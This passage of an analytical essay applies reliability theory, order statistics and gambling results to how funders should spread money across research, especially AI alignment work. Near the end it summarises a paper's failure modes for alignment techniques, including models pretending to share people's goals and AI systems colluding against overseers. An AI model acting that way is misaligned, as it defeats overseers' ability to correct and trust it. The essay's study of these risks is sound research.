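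So far every project has been the same size. A funder can usually choose between a few large grants and many small ones, and this choice affects both the number of projects and each one's chance of success.

*Optimal Allocations in the Construction of k-out-of-n Reliability Systems* (Ross, Derman and Lieberman, 1973; journal version 1974) studies this choice. A builder has a budget A and can make up to n components, at least k of which must work. A component that receives x of the budget works with probability P(x), where P is the same for all components, rises with x and starts from P(0) = 0. The builder wants to divide A to maximize the probability that at least k components work.

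The answer depends on how money reduces the chance of failure, 1 − P(x). The report's condition uses the logarithm of this chance because equal steps in the logarithm are equal proportional changes in the chance.

- **If log(1 − P(x)) is convex**, each extra pound removes a smaller proportion of the remaining chance of failure than the pound before. The best division is then equal shares, A/n for each component, whatever k is.
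- **If log(1 − P(x)) is concave**, each extra pound removes a larger proportion than the pound before. If one working component is enough, the best plan is then to put everything into one.

A straight line counts as both. Each pound then cuts the chance of failure by the same proportion wherever the builder spends it, so every way of splitting the money is equally good when k = 1.

For a convex example, let P(x) = x/(1 + x). A project that receives one unit fails half the time, one that receives two fails a third of the time, and one that receives three fails a quarter of the time. The first unit halves the chance of failure, the second removes a third of what remains and the third removes a quarter. Three units can then buy the following chances of overall success:

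| Advances needed (k) | One project of 3 units | Two projects of 1.5 units | Three projects of 1 unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |

Three equal projects are best in every row. The proof works by evening out the shares of two projects at a time. Suppose one gets 1.5 units and another gets 0.5. The chance that at least one succeeds is 0.73, and the chance that both do is 0.20. Giving each project one unit raises these chances to 0.75 and 0.25, so the change helps whether the programme still needs one advance or two from this pair. Ross and colleagues show that, under the convexity condition, evening out two unequal shares always raises both chances, so any unequal division can be improved.

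Convexity may be common once a project is properly under way. Suppose each further pound removes a fixed proportion of a project's chance of failure, but nobody knows how large that proportion is because nobody knows how hard the project is. Averaging over this uncertainty always gives a convex curve, because a project that has spent a lot without succeeding is probably one of the hard ones, and the next pound is less likely to help.

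This result implies that research should be divided into ever smaller projects. In the example, dividing the three units among very many tiny projects would raise the chance of getting two advances from 0.50 to 0.80. That is implausible for real laboratories, which need people and equipment before they can discover anything. Bobtcheff and colleagues suggest that $100,000 has practically no chance of producing a sophisticated invention. They cite data on 4,274 lines of business within firms, in which the probability of getting any patent follows an S-shaped curve as research spending rises.

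Start-up costs can reverse the advice, because projects need to be large enough to be viable before it makes sense to add more. Suppose each project must spend one unit of money on setting up, and every further unit removes 63% of its remaining chance of failure. With six units and k = 2, two projects have a 0.75 chance of both succeeding. Dividing the money among three projects gives a 0.69 chance of at least two successes, and dividing it among four gives 0.51. Funding a spare project leaves too little for the others. With twelve units there is enough for a spare, and three projects (0.993) are slightly better than two (0.987) or four (0.991).

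The simplest concave case is P(x) = x, up to x = 1, where success is certain. Each pound adds the same amount to the chance of success, so each removes a larger proportion of the remaining chance of failure than the one before. With a budget of 0.6 and k = 1, a single project has a 0.6 chance of success, while two projects given 0.3 each have a 0.51 chance of at least one success.

Suppose success needs k advances, where k is more than one, and a builder must commit all the money at once. Derman, Lieberman and Ross (1972) proved in *Assembly of Systems Having Maximum Reliability* that every component that gets money should then get the same amount, but they found no neat formula for how many components to fund. The later report adds that the best number is exactly k when the budget is almost enough to make k successes certain, and large when the budget is very small.

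A 1956 theorem by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding helps to explain why. With P(x) = x, the average number of successes equals the budget, however the builder divides it. The division only changes how far the actual number is likely to be from this average. According to *Remembering Wassily Hoeffding* (2009), he showed that, for a given average, the number of successes is most spread out when every available project has the same chance. If the average is well below k, overall success requires luck, and a wide spread makes a lucky result more likely. When the average is close to k, a wide spread mostly adds to the risk of falling short, so it is safer to have a few projects that nearly always work.

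However, a few large stakes can also be the riskier choice, depending on what the money buys. Fokkink, Meester and Pelekis (2020), in *Optimizing stakes in simultaneous bets*, considered an investor who divides money among start-up companies and needs a certain total return. Each company has the same chance of success however much it receives, but a larger investment brings a larger payoff. They proved that a few large stakes are best for a range of odds and required returns, within the cases where the required return is above the average return.

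Suppose each company has a 30% chance of success, and the investor needs companies holding at least half the money to succeed. An investor with two equal stakes reaches this goal 51% of the time, and one with ten equal stakes reaches it 15% of the time. Concentrating the money widens the spread of results in this model but narrows it in the model with P(x) = x. A funder therefore needs to know whether a larger grant makes a project more likely to succeed or makes its success more valuable.

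### Paying for one attempt at a time

A funder who sees each result before paying for the next project may be able to do better. Ross and colleagues solved the case with P(x) = x and k = 2, for a budget y of at most 1 and up to n attempts. The best policy is to spend y/n on each attempt until one succeeds, and then to stake everything that is left on the next attempt. The chance of getting both successes is

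(1 − y/n)ⁿ + y − 1.

While two successes are still needed, the builder has to keep money back for the second. After the first success, the remaining problem is a best-shot one with a concave curve, so the policy changes and the builder puts the remaining money into a single attempt.

For budgets between 1 and 2 the rule changes slightly. One unit guarantees a success, so if the budget is more than n/(n − 1), the builder should spend only the excess over 1 on the next attempt. If that attempt works, the remaining unit makes the second success certain. If it fails, one unit is left for the other attempts. Here is what the option of waiting is worth with k = 2 and up to ten attempts:

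| Budget | Two equal projects at once | Ten equal projects at once | Up to ten projects, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| 1.5 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.67 |

Waiting helps most in the two larger budgets, where an early success frees money for a much stronger second attempt. Ross and colleagues conjectured a similar rule for any k but could not prove it. If log(1 − P(x)) is convex, equal shares are still the best plan after every result, so waiting doesn't improve the chance of success and a funder might as well start all the projects together. Running ten attempts one after another may take ten times as long.

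The problem becomes easier if the goal is fixed and the budget is not. To get k successes at the lowest average cost, the builder should give each attempt the amount x that minimises x/P(x), the average cost of one success. This amount is the same for any k, because needing three successes means solving the one-success problem three times. In the example with start-up costs, each attempt should get about 2.1 units, which gives it a 68% chance of success and brings the average cost of each advance to about 3.1 units. If there are no start-up costs and the curve is strictly convex, there is no best size, because a smaller attempt always costs less per success.

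In research, good proposals may also arrive unpredictably. *Optimal Allocation of Resources in Systems* (Derman, Lieberman and Ross, 1974) describes a funder who sends proposals to referees one at a time and decides how much to give each one that gets a good review. The funder wants the greatest total return, not a certain number of successes. If each extra dollar in a grant returns more than the last, the first well-reviewed proposal should get everything. If each extra dollar returns less, the funder should save some money for later proposals, and should save more when more are still to come. When the return is the logarithm of the grant, a well-reviewed proposal should get 1/(1 + (n − 1)p) of the remaining money, where n is the number of proposals left, including the current one, and p is the chance of a good review. With ten proposals left and a 30% chance, that share is 27%.

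### Where research departs from these models

These results assume that the funder knows each project's chance of success. Bien treats p as a given constant, which is reasonable for a spacecraft part that engineers can test many times. Nobody can test a research idea that way before funding it. Errors in p also matter more when k is larger. If projects that seem to have a 20% chance of success really have a 10% chance, the chance of at least one success in twenty falls from 0.99 to 0.88. The chance of at least three falls from 0.79 to 0.32, and the return from each added project keeps rising until the twentieth project instead of the tenth.

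The funder also learns about p from the results. Suppose an approach is either sound, with a 40% chance of success per attempt, or hopeless, and the two are equally likely. The first attempt has a 20% chance of success. The chance falls to 15% after one failure and 11% after two. A different approach with an 18% chance is therefore the better choice after one failure.

*Give Up to Get More* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI models that can make several attempts at each of many problems. If success is easy to check, each failure lowers the estimated chance of solving that problem, and the next attempt should go to the problem with the highest estimate. If the success rates are known and the attempts have to be assigned in advance, most should go to problems of intermediate difficulty, and the hardest may get none. That advice maximises the number of problems solved, so it would be a bad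 guide if the hardest problem had to be solved. The formulas for k-of-n structures also assume that projects succeed or fail independently, which is false when several rest on the same doubtful idea.

Another assumption is that any three successes are as good as any other three. Fifteen projects with a 20% chance each have a 0.60 chance of producing at least three successes. But if there are three different problems to solve, with five projects working on each, the chance of solving them all is only 0.30, because several solutions to the same problem count as one. Many of the conditions that writers such as Soares list cannot replace one another. For example, being able to recognise a real solution does not make up for lacking the time to use it.

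Nobody knows k. Leike names one hard unsolved problem, while Soares lists about fifteen conditions. A funder who is unsure should average a project's value over the possible values of k, which can remove the rising returns. Suppose k is equally likely to be any number from one to five, and each project has a 20% chance of succeeding. The first project then adds 0.04 to the probability of overall success, because there is a one-in-five chance that a single advance is enough. The tenth adds 0.039 and the 21st adds 0.025, so returns never rise. A small programme is therefore worth more to a funder who is unsure about k than to one who is certain that k is three, but only because one or two advances might be enough. If the possible values of k were three, four and five, the first two projects would again add nothing by themselves.

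## When do long shots beat dependable projects?

So far, we have assumed that each project either produces an advance or produces nothing. Real results vary in quality, and overall success requires at least k of them to clear a quality bar. Long shots vary much more than ordinary projects, which makes them more likely to clear a high bar but less likely to clear a low one.

### The height of the bar

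Suppose a funder can choose between two types of project that cost the same. The quality of each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). A dependable project has an average quality of 50 and a spread (standard deviation) of 5. A long shot is slightly worse on average, at 45, but much less predictable, with a spread of 20.

To clear a bar of 60, a dependable project has to do two standard deviations better than its average, which happens 2.3% of the time. A long shot has to do only three-quarters of a standard deviation better, which happens 23% of the time. If the bar is 45 instead, the dependable project clears it 84% of the time and the long shot 50% of the time. With ten independent projects, the chances of overall success are:

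| Bar | Advances needed (k) | Ten dependable projects | Ten long shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 1 | over 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 45 | 3 | over 0.999 | 0.95 |
| 45 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 60 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 60 | 3 | 0.001 | 0.40 |
| 60 | 8 | almost 0 | 0.0002 |

The dependable projects do better in every row with a bar of 45, and the long shots do better in every row with a bar of 60. The value of k changes only the size of the advantage, because raising each project's chance of clearing the bar raises the chance of at least k successes for any k. The two types are equally good at a bar of about 51.7, which a project of either type has a 37% chance of clearing.

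If ordinary work falls well short of the bar, long shots are the better choice even in a weakest-link structure, where many projects must all succeed. The chance of success may still be tiny.

For the same reason, mixing the two types doesn't help when all projects face the same known bar and succeed or fail independently. Mixing helps when different parts of the problem have different bars. Suppose success needs one breakthrough of quality 75 or more from six projects, and five adequate results of quality 45 or more from another six. Using long shots for the breakthrough and dependable projects for the rest gives a 0.26 chance of success, compared with 0.04 for twelve long shots and almost zero for twelve dependable projects.

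### The quality of the k-th best result

Sometimes there is no fixed bar. Better results make the outcome better, but the weakest of the k necessary results limits how good it can be. In that case k does affect which type of project is better. Here is the average quality of the best result from ten projects, the third best, and so on:

| Rank | Ten dependable projects | Ten long shots |
|---|---|---|
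| Best | 57.7 | 75.8 |
| 3rd | 53.3 | 58.1 |
| 4th | 51.9 | 52.5 |
| 5th | 50.6 | 47.5 |
| 8th | 46.7 | 31.9 |

Long shots are better if success depends on the fourth-best result or a higher one, and dependable projects are better if it depends on the fifth-best or lower. With a hundred projects, long shots are better down to about the 37th-best result. The cut-off is close to 37% of the projects because 37% of each type have results above 51.7.

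*Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests* (Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler, 2004) found a similar rule for contests in which a fixed proportion of contestants win. A contestant should take more risk if fewer than half will win, and less if more than half will. The cut-off between long shots and dependable projects is below half because long shots do worse on average.

The choice between long shots and dependable projects depends partly on whether the average of the necessary results sets the outcome or the weakest one does. Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2009), in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, compare two pools of ideas scored out of ten. Every idea in one pool scores 5, while half the ideas in the other score 9 and half score 1. Both pools average 5, but the best idea in the second is much better. They add that this logic extends to choosing the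 best several ideas, which is true if only their average matters. With ten ideas in each pool, the best eight average 6 in the uneven pool and 5 in the uniform one. But the eighth-best idea in the uneven pool scores only 1, so the uniform pool is better if all eight have to be decent.

### Fat tails

Hits-based giving makes most sense if a few results are worth vastly more than the rest, which does not happen under a bell curve. The usual model is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a result exceeds x is x^(−α), for any x of at least 1. A smaller α makes very large results more common. With α = 2, a result has a one in four chance of exceeding 2, a one in 100 chance of exceeding 10 and a one in 10,000 chance of exceeding 100.

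Kratz (2013), in *There is a VaR beyond usual approximations*, a study of financial risk, gives a formula for the average size of Pareto draws after sorting them. For the r-th largest of n draws it is

Γ(n + 1) · Γ(r − 1/α) / [Γ(r) · Γ(n + 1 − 1/α)].

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers between the integers. For a whole number m, Γ(m) is (m − 1)!. Dividing the formula for one rank by the formula for the rank above it leaves something much simpler:

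average of the (r + 1)-th largest = (1 − 1/(αr)) × average of the r-th largest.

With α = 2, the largest draw is on average twice the average of the second-largest and about 2.7 times that of the third-largest, however many draws there are. A funder who needs three advances of similar quality must therefore plan for a quality well below that of the largest draw.

The formula works only when r is greater than 1/α. If α is 0.8, for instance, the largest draw has an infinite average, but the second-largest has a finite one. An unlimited upside can therefore justify almost any long shot if one advance is enough, but this argument fails when success needs two.

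Needing several advances also makes an extremely high bar much harder to reach. *On tail behaviour of k-th upper order statistics* (2015) uses the same binomial sum as before to give the chance that the k-th largest of n draws clears a bar. If each project has only a small chance p of clearing the bar, the chance that at least k do is roughly C(n, k) · pᵏ. With ten Pareto projects, α = 2 and a bar of 10, the chance that at least one clears the bar is about 0.096, and the chance that at least three do is about 0.0001. Raising the bar to 100 divides the chance of at least one success by about a hundred and the chance of at least three by about a million.

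### A fixed number or a fixed share

The case for fat tails depends on how k changes as the field grows. We can compare these Pareto projects with a dependable project that always produces exactly 2, the Pareto average when α = 2. The table shows the average size of the k-th largest Pareto result, first with k fixed at three and then with k fixed at 30% of the projects.

| Projects (n) | k = 3 | k = 30% of n |
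|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 6.7 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 21.0 | 1.8 |

With k fixed at three, the fat-tailed choice keeps improving without limit as the number of projects grows. The third-largest result grows roughly in proportion to n^(1/α), so a hundred times as many projects make it about ten times as large. A best-shot problem, which needs only one advance, has the same growth rate. In this respect, a problem that needs three advances is more like a best-shot problem than a weakest-link one.

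When k is a fixed share of n, the outcome settles at a quantile, the level which that share of results exceed. Here 30% of results exceed about 1.83, so the dependable projects win, and adding more fat-tailed projects makes that more certain. Enormous results at the top don't raise the result at the cut-off. Funders can raise it only by improving results across much of the field, which is what broad coverage tries to do. Fat-tailed projects would still win if success needed fewer than a quarter of the projects, because a quarter of Pareto results exceed 2.

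*A strong ergodic theorem for extreme and intermediate order statistics* (2017) sets out the statistical names for these cases. A sorted result is *extreme* if its rank from the top or bottom stays fixed as n grows, and *central* if its rank approaches a fixed share of n strictly between 0 and 1. It is *intermediate* if its rank grows without limit but becomes a vanishing share of n. If k grew like the square root of n, the k-th largest result would still grow with n when tails are fat, but more slowly than if k were fixed. A hundred times as many projects would make it about three times as large, rather than ten.

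In research, k probably stays fixed in most cases. If safe AI requires solving three technical problems, funding another fifty teams does not add a fourth. But if 90% of developers must adopt a technique, the number of adopters needed grows with the number of developers. The number of research problems could also grow if each new generation of AI systems brought new ones. If new problems appeared as fast as funders added projects, the advantage of fat tails would stop growing.

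### Bold play

Gambling theory has a similar result about risk. Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage studied a gambler who wants to turn a small sum into a larger one and can choose how much to stake on each even-money round. According to *How to Gamble If You're In a Hurry* (Ekhad and Zeilberger, 2011), Dubins and Savage proved that if the chance of winning a round is at most one half, the best strategy is *bold play*, which means staking everything, or just enough to reach the goal if that is less. If the chance is at least one half, the best strategy is *timid play*, which means staking the minimum each time.

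Suppose the gambler has $10 and needs $20. If each round has a 40% chance of winning, staking all $10 works 40% of the time, while betting a dollar at a time works only 1.7% of the time. If each round has a 60% chance, a single large bet works 60% of the time and dollar bets work 98.3% of the time. Luck averages out over many small bets, so the gambler tends to reach $20 when the odds are favourable and lose everything when they aren't. The quality bar has a similar effect on research, because if ordinary work usually falls short of the bar, steady work makes falling short more certain.

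A deadline can justify boldness even when the odds are good. In an example from Ekhad and Zeilberger, a gambler with a 60% chance of winning each round wants to turn $100 into $200. Timid play almost always succeeds but takes 500 rounds on average. Staking about a tenth of the money each time succeeds 99.99% of the time and takes about 45 rounds. With only one round left, the gambler must stake everything for a 60% chance of success, and even with three rounds the best chance is about 65%. Someone who thinks transformative AI is very close could therefore favour long shots while agreeing that patient work would succeed if there were time.

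The gambling analogy is imperfect because the gambler is building up one total, which is closer to Lintz's 100-point model than to a k-of-n structure. Also, a lost bet takes away money already won, while a failed research project leaves earlier advances in place.

Bold play is not always best, even when the odds are bad. *Subfair red-and-black with a limit* (Heath, Pruitt and Sudderth, 1972) considers a casino that caps each stake. If the cap is the goal divided by a whole number (a half, a third, a quarter and so on), the gambler should still bet as much as possible. For some caps between these fractions, that may not be the best strategy. *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* describes another exception, which Dubins found, where the odds are always unfavourable but change with the gambler's fortune. Funders face both complications, because an unusual research agenda can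 absorb only so much money at once and its prospects may change as it grows. The argument for bold play therefore supports accepting more risk when ordinary work falls short, but it is a weak case for staking a whole budget on one idea.

### What experiments and contests show

These results assume that attempts are like random draws and that people benefit from the best ones. The published version of the paper on idea generation, Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010), tested part of this with 44 students from a product design course. Groups of four had half an hour to think of new products for a sports shop or for student rooms. Every student tried both working as a group throughout and a *hybrid* arrangement, in which members worked alone for ten minutes and then together for twenty. A panel of 41 business students then rated the commercial value of the 443 ideas, and 88 potential customers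 rated how likely they were to buy each product.

Hybrid groups produced about 28 ideas each, compared with 12 for the others. Their average idea scored about 0.3 points higher on a ten-point scale, but their five best ideas scored almost 0.9 points higher, so comparing only averages would have missed most of the benefit. There was no clear difference in the spread of quality, and the two panels' ratings disagreed about which groups' ideas varied more. The improvement came from having more ideas and better ones on average, so the experiment is good evidence for making more attempts but not for choosing riskier ones.

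*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) is a much larger study that comes closer to testing spread. It analysed 9,661 contests on TopCoder, a platform where programmers compete to write software. Competitors worked in virtual rooms, nearly always of 15 to 20 people, and several rooms worked on the same problem. Room sizes varied mainly because some people didn't turn up, so the researchers could compare rooms of different sizes on the same problem, after adjusting for the competitors' skill.

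Each additional competitor lowered the average score by 4.6 points, from a typical level of about 283, and the 90th percentile by 9.4 points. The researchers attribute this to weaker incentives, because each person had less chance of winning. But the best score in the room fell by only 0.9 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The extra attempt at an excellent solution seems to have made up for most of the lost effort.

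The effect of adding competitors also depended on the type of problem. About half the problems drew on a single area of knowledge, such as geometry, and usually had a standard solution method. On these, each extra competitor lowered the best score by 5.5 points. On problems that combined several areas, where the right approach was less obvious and scores varied more, each extra competitor raised the best score by about 2.2 points. This fits the idea that more attempts help most when results are hard to predict.

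Neither study shows what happens when success needs several advances. Everyone in a TopCoder room was trying to solve the same problem, and one good solution was enough. On the problems that combined several areas, an extra competitor raised the best score but lowered the average by about 2.3 points, so the effect on the third- or fifth-best solution could have been positive or negative. Girotra and colleagues looked at the top five ideas, but they averaged the scores, which lets one brilliant idea make up for four mediocre ones. Participants in both studies worked for minutes rather than years, and nobody had to combine the results into a working whole.

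### Can anyone pick long shots in advance?

One objection to outlier-seeking research is that nobody knows beforehand which strange idea will work. The brainstorming experiment supports this, since the correlation between groups' rankings of their own ideas and the judges' ratings was below 0.2. The five ideas that hybrid groups chose as their best scored about the same as their average idea, so the groups might have done as well by choosing at random.

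But a funder of long shots needs to recognise when a project's possible outcomes vary widely, which is easier than recognising a winner. TopCoder's designers recorded how many areas of knowledge each problem involved before anyone tried to solve it, and this number predicted how much the scores would vary. A problem about stacking playing cards over the edge of a table involved one area, and 82% of its 264 submissions were correct. A problem about basketball strategy combined geometry, graph theory and other mathematics. Of the 338 people who opened it, 66 submitted an answer and 47 were right. A research funder could look for similar signs, such as whether a project has an established method or whether experts disagree sharply about its prospects.

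Misjudging the long shots' spread matters more than misjudging their average, though. With a bar of 60 and k = 3, ten long shots have a 0.40 chance of success if their spread is 20, but only 0.025 if it is 10. With a spread of 20, their average could fall from 45 to 20 before their chance of success was as low as the dependable projects'. An idea that will probably fail can still be worth funding, but only if it could turn out to be more than fairly good.

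Some projects may only look like long shots. Suppose half of the ten have an average of 45 and a spread of just 5, which makes them slightly worse than ordinary projects. If one advance is enough, the chance of success falls from 0.92 to 0.73. If three are necessary, it falls from 0.40 to 0.08, so poor selection does much more harm when success needs several advances. Even so, this portfolio would do better than ten dependable projects, whose chances in the two cases are 0.21 and 0.001. These figures also assume that people can recognise an advance once they have it, but a surprising result may be a false positive.

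### The argument over unusual alignment research

Much of the disagreement over high-variance alignment research is about how hard alignment is. If it is near the P versus NP end of Olah's difficulty scale, ordinary projects will fall well short of solving it, and it makes sense to fund neglected theoretical agendas even if nearly all of them fail.

Leike's view favours dependable projects. If the improving audit results he cites at Anthropic mean that ordinary methods are getting better, long shots become much less appealing. Suppose the average quality of a dependable project rose from 50 to 58. Such a project would then clear a bar of 60 about 34% of the time, compared with 23% for a long shot. But those audits cover behaviour that people can still judge, so better scores are a poor guide to how high the bar is for behaviour that people can no longer judge.

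Hubinger's position is harder to place on either side. An Apollo-sized problem would have many parts with moderate bars and plenty of dependable work. But he doubts how much we can learn from today's models, so a few components could have much higher bars, which would justify long shots for those components only. The steam-engine estimates in *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* fit this pattern, since they put far less work into thermodynamics than into inspecting boilers. They may understate the work needed to find such a theory, because research that led nowhere is easy to leave out.

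Nobody knows where the bar is, so a funder has to allow for several possibilities, and the number of advances needed, k, then matters again. Suppose the bar is equally likely to be 45 or 60. If success needs three advances, ten long shots have a 0.67 chance of success and ten dependable projects have a 0.50 chance. If it needs five, the chance for the long shots falls to 0.34, while the chance for the dependable projects stays at 0.50. Two funders who are equally unsure how difficult alignment is could therefore reasonably choose opposite strategies if one expects to need three advances and the other expects to need five.

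Neglect is a separate reason to fund an agenda. If a particular problem has to be solved and nobody is working on it, even a modest and predictable project there is likely to be pivotal, while a crowded agenda can still be a long shot. An agenda may be neglected because capable researchers looked at it and found it unpromising. That is evidence of a low average, but how much a low average matters depends on the bar. A long shot with a spread of 20 is as likely as a dependable project to clear a bar of 60 even if its average is only 20. It needs an average of 35 to match the dependable project at a bar of 55, and 44 at a bar of 52. Expert scepticism should therefore count for much more when dependable projects already come close to the bar.

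## What changes when approaches succeed or fail together?

Most of the calculations so far treat projects as independent, meaning that one project's failure doesn't change the others' chances. But projects often share an assumption, a training method or a source of data, and one mistake there can make them all fail. Sharing a cause of failure lowers the odds of overall success if one successful project is enough, but it can raise them if many must succeed.

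### Where the effect turns

If ten projects with a 30% chance each, as before, always succeed or fail together, the chance of overall success is 0.30 for every k, the same as for a single project. If the projects are independent, the chance is higher than that up to k = 4 (where it is 0.35) and lower from k = 5 (where it is 0.15).

Full dependence is an extreme case. More often, projects share a premise, such as that people can read a model's intentions from its internal activity. Suppose the premise has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, each project has a 60% chance of success, independent of the others. If it is false, they all fail. Each project's overall chance is still 30%.

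| Advances needed (k) | Independent | Shared premise | Full dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 7 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.000006 | 0.003 | 0.30 |

The average number of successes is three in every column, but when the ten projects share a premise, they tend to produce either about six successes or none. This is bad for a programme that needs one success and good for a programme that needs five. As with bold play, a wide spread helps when the average result would fall short of what is needed.

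Suppose a common cause gives every project the same chance of success, P, which varies with circumstances but averages p. The chance that all n projects fail is then the average of (1 − P)ⁿ, and the chance that all succeed is the average of Pⁿ. Both curves bend upwards, so total failure and total success are both more likely than if P were always equal to p. This hurts best-shot structures and helps weakest-link ones.

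For values of k in between, the chance of overall success is an S-shaped function of P. It bends upwards until P reaches (k − 1)/(n − 1) and downwards after that. So a slight common cause helps if

k > 1 + p(n − 1).

With ten projects and p = 0.3, the right side is 3.7, so a slight common cause helps from k = 4, but full dependence helps only from k = 5. In practice, dependence switches from harmful to helpful when k is close to the number of successes the programme expects. *Quantifying Dependence Effects on k-out-of-n Reliability Relative to the Independent Benchmark* (2026) covers more general kinds of dependence and derives how much weight each contribution to the dependence has in the system's reliability.

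Leike's plan for an automated alignment researcher would deliberately create a common cause of success or failure. In the earlier example, four unrelated teams each have an 80% chance of solving their problem, so the chance that all four problems are solved is 41%. If one automated researcher worked on all four, and its competence decided every result, that chance would be 80%. But if any one solution were enough, the unrelated teams would have a 99.8% chance of success, while the automated researcher would still have 80%.

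### The effective number of approaches

A common way to express dependence is to ask how many independent approaches a group is worth. If every pair in a group of n has the same correlation ρ, which is 0 for independent results and 1 for identical ones, the effective number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

This is the number of independent results whose average would vary as much as the group's average does. It cannot exceed 1/ρ, however large the group. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different small models on estimation questions. By this formula, thirty such models are equivalent to 1.65 independent ones, and a million to 1.7.

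The effective number is a useful warning, but it does not determine the chance of success. The ten projects with a shared premise have a correlation of 0.43 and an effective number of about 2.1 independent projects. Ten other projects that all succeed or all fail together 43% of the time, and are independent otherwise, would have the same correlation and effective number. But their chance of at least one success would be 0.68 instead of 0.50, and the chance that all ten succeed would be 0.13 instead of 0.003. A funder therefore needs to know what the common cause is and how it would affect the projects.

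### Defence in depth

Engineers call layered protection, such as OpenAI's stacked defences, *defence in depth*. In James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, each protection is a slice with holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Layered protection is a best-shot structure, so common causes of failure can only make it less safe. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, credit the nuclear industry with leading the study of such causes, beginning with a guideline in 1975.

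The simplest engineering model attributes a fixed fraction β of each part's failures to a cause that disables every part at once. The ten safety techniques from the earlier example each fail 10% of the time, so if they were independent, all ten would fail together once in ten billion times. If β is a tenth, the common cause alone disables all ten 1% of the time.

Nobody can confirm a failure rate as low as one in ten billion by testing. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that at very low failure rates, experiments cannot justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They also found the other arguments for independence too weak to treat it as an axiom. The same problem applies to assuming that layers of AI safety fail independently.

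### Which alignment techniques share failure modes?

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Leonard Dung and Florian Mai looked for common causes among seven alignment techniques:

- *Human feedback* trains a model on people's ratings of its outputs.
- *AI feedback* replaces many of those ratings with an AI's, based on written principles.
- *Weak-to-strong generalisation* uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model, in the hope that the model will do better than its supervisor.
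- *Debate* trains AIs to argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.
- *Representation engineering* finds patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and adjusts them.
- *Scientist AI* is a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions but has no goals of its own to pursue.
- *Iterated amplification* has a person break a task into easier parts for weaker AIs, trains a stronger AI on the combined work, and repeats the process.

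They compared these with seven *failure modes*, conditions in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing:

- **Tax:** developers cannot or will not pay the *safety tax*, the extra cost or lost performance that comes with the technique.
- **Jumps:** AI capabilities become extreme, or advance in sudden jumps.
- **Deception:** early in training, models start pretending to share people's goals.
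- **Collusion:** AI systems work together against the people overseeing them.
- **Spillover:** training on something narrow, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.
- **Checking:** judging a piece of work is not much easier than producing it.
- **Generalisation:** what a model learns from alignment training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways.

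In the table, "yes" means the condition could defeat the technique. An asterisk marks a cell that conflicts with the paper's text.

| Technique | Tax | Jumps | Deception | Collusion | Spillover | Checking | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
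| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes* |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear* | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no* | no* | no | no | yes |

Dung and Mai reached these judgements by reasoning from published work, without new experiments or a survey of experts. For example, they considered human feedback safe from collusion because no second AI takes part, but vulnerable to extreme capabilities because people cannot accurately rate work they don't understand.

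The first three techniques have a low safety tax and share five failure modes. All three build on the usual way of making a language model, in which developers train it on a huge amount of text and then adjust its behaviour with examples and feedback. They also depend on checking work being easier than doing it. The two techniques with the highest safety tax, Scientist AI and iterated amplification, avoid most of these problems, but a company that used them would risk falling behind its rivals.

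A rough calculation shows how much the overlap matters. Suppose each of the seven conditions has an independent 10% chance of occurring, and that it defeats every technique marked "yes". Human feedback then works 59% of the time. Adding AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation leaves the figure at 59%, because everything that defeats human feedback defeats them too. Representation engineering works 81% of the time, and adding human feedback to it changes nothing. Adding debate raises the figure to 87%, although debate alone is no better than human feedback. (This treats debate's unclear cost as affordable.)

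The case for pairing debate with representation engineering is that debate could expose early deception, while representation engineering is less vulnerable to most of the conditions that threaten debate. Dung and Mai say the combination would prevent almost all the failure modes, and they want much more research on fitting debate into ordinary training. But no leading system uses debate yet, and it is still unclear whether it works in practice. It may also be hard to combine with current methods, because debate assumes a model gains its abilities and alignment in the same process.

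The asterisks affect some of these conclusions. In their discussion, Dung and Mai describe representation engineering as prone to deception but not to the other problems that threaten debate. Their table and detailed analysis add dangerous generalisation, which also threatens debate, so the two approaches share a failure mode. The table lists neither deception nor collusion as a failure mode of iterated amplification, but Dung and Mai warn in the text that AIs working on different parts of a task may be prone to both. If the text is right, iterated amplification has four failure modes instead of two and looks much less attractive. They also call extreme capabilities a failure mode of Scientist AI in the text, while the table has a question mark there.

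Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and its results are best treated as hypotheses to test. A "yes" in their table could mean a 2% chance of failure or a 90% chance. They deliberately chose general failure modes, which different techniques are likely to share. They also left out monitoring and other safeguards that can limit the damage from a misaligned model, so a developer's full set of defences could be more varied than the table suggests.

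### Do separate efforts fail separately?

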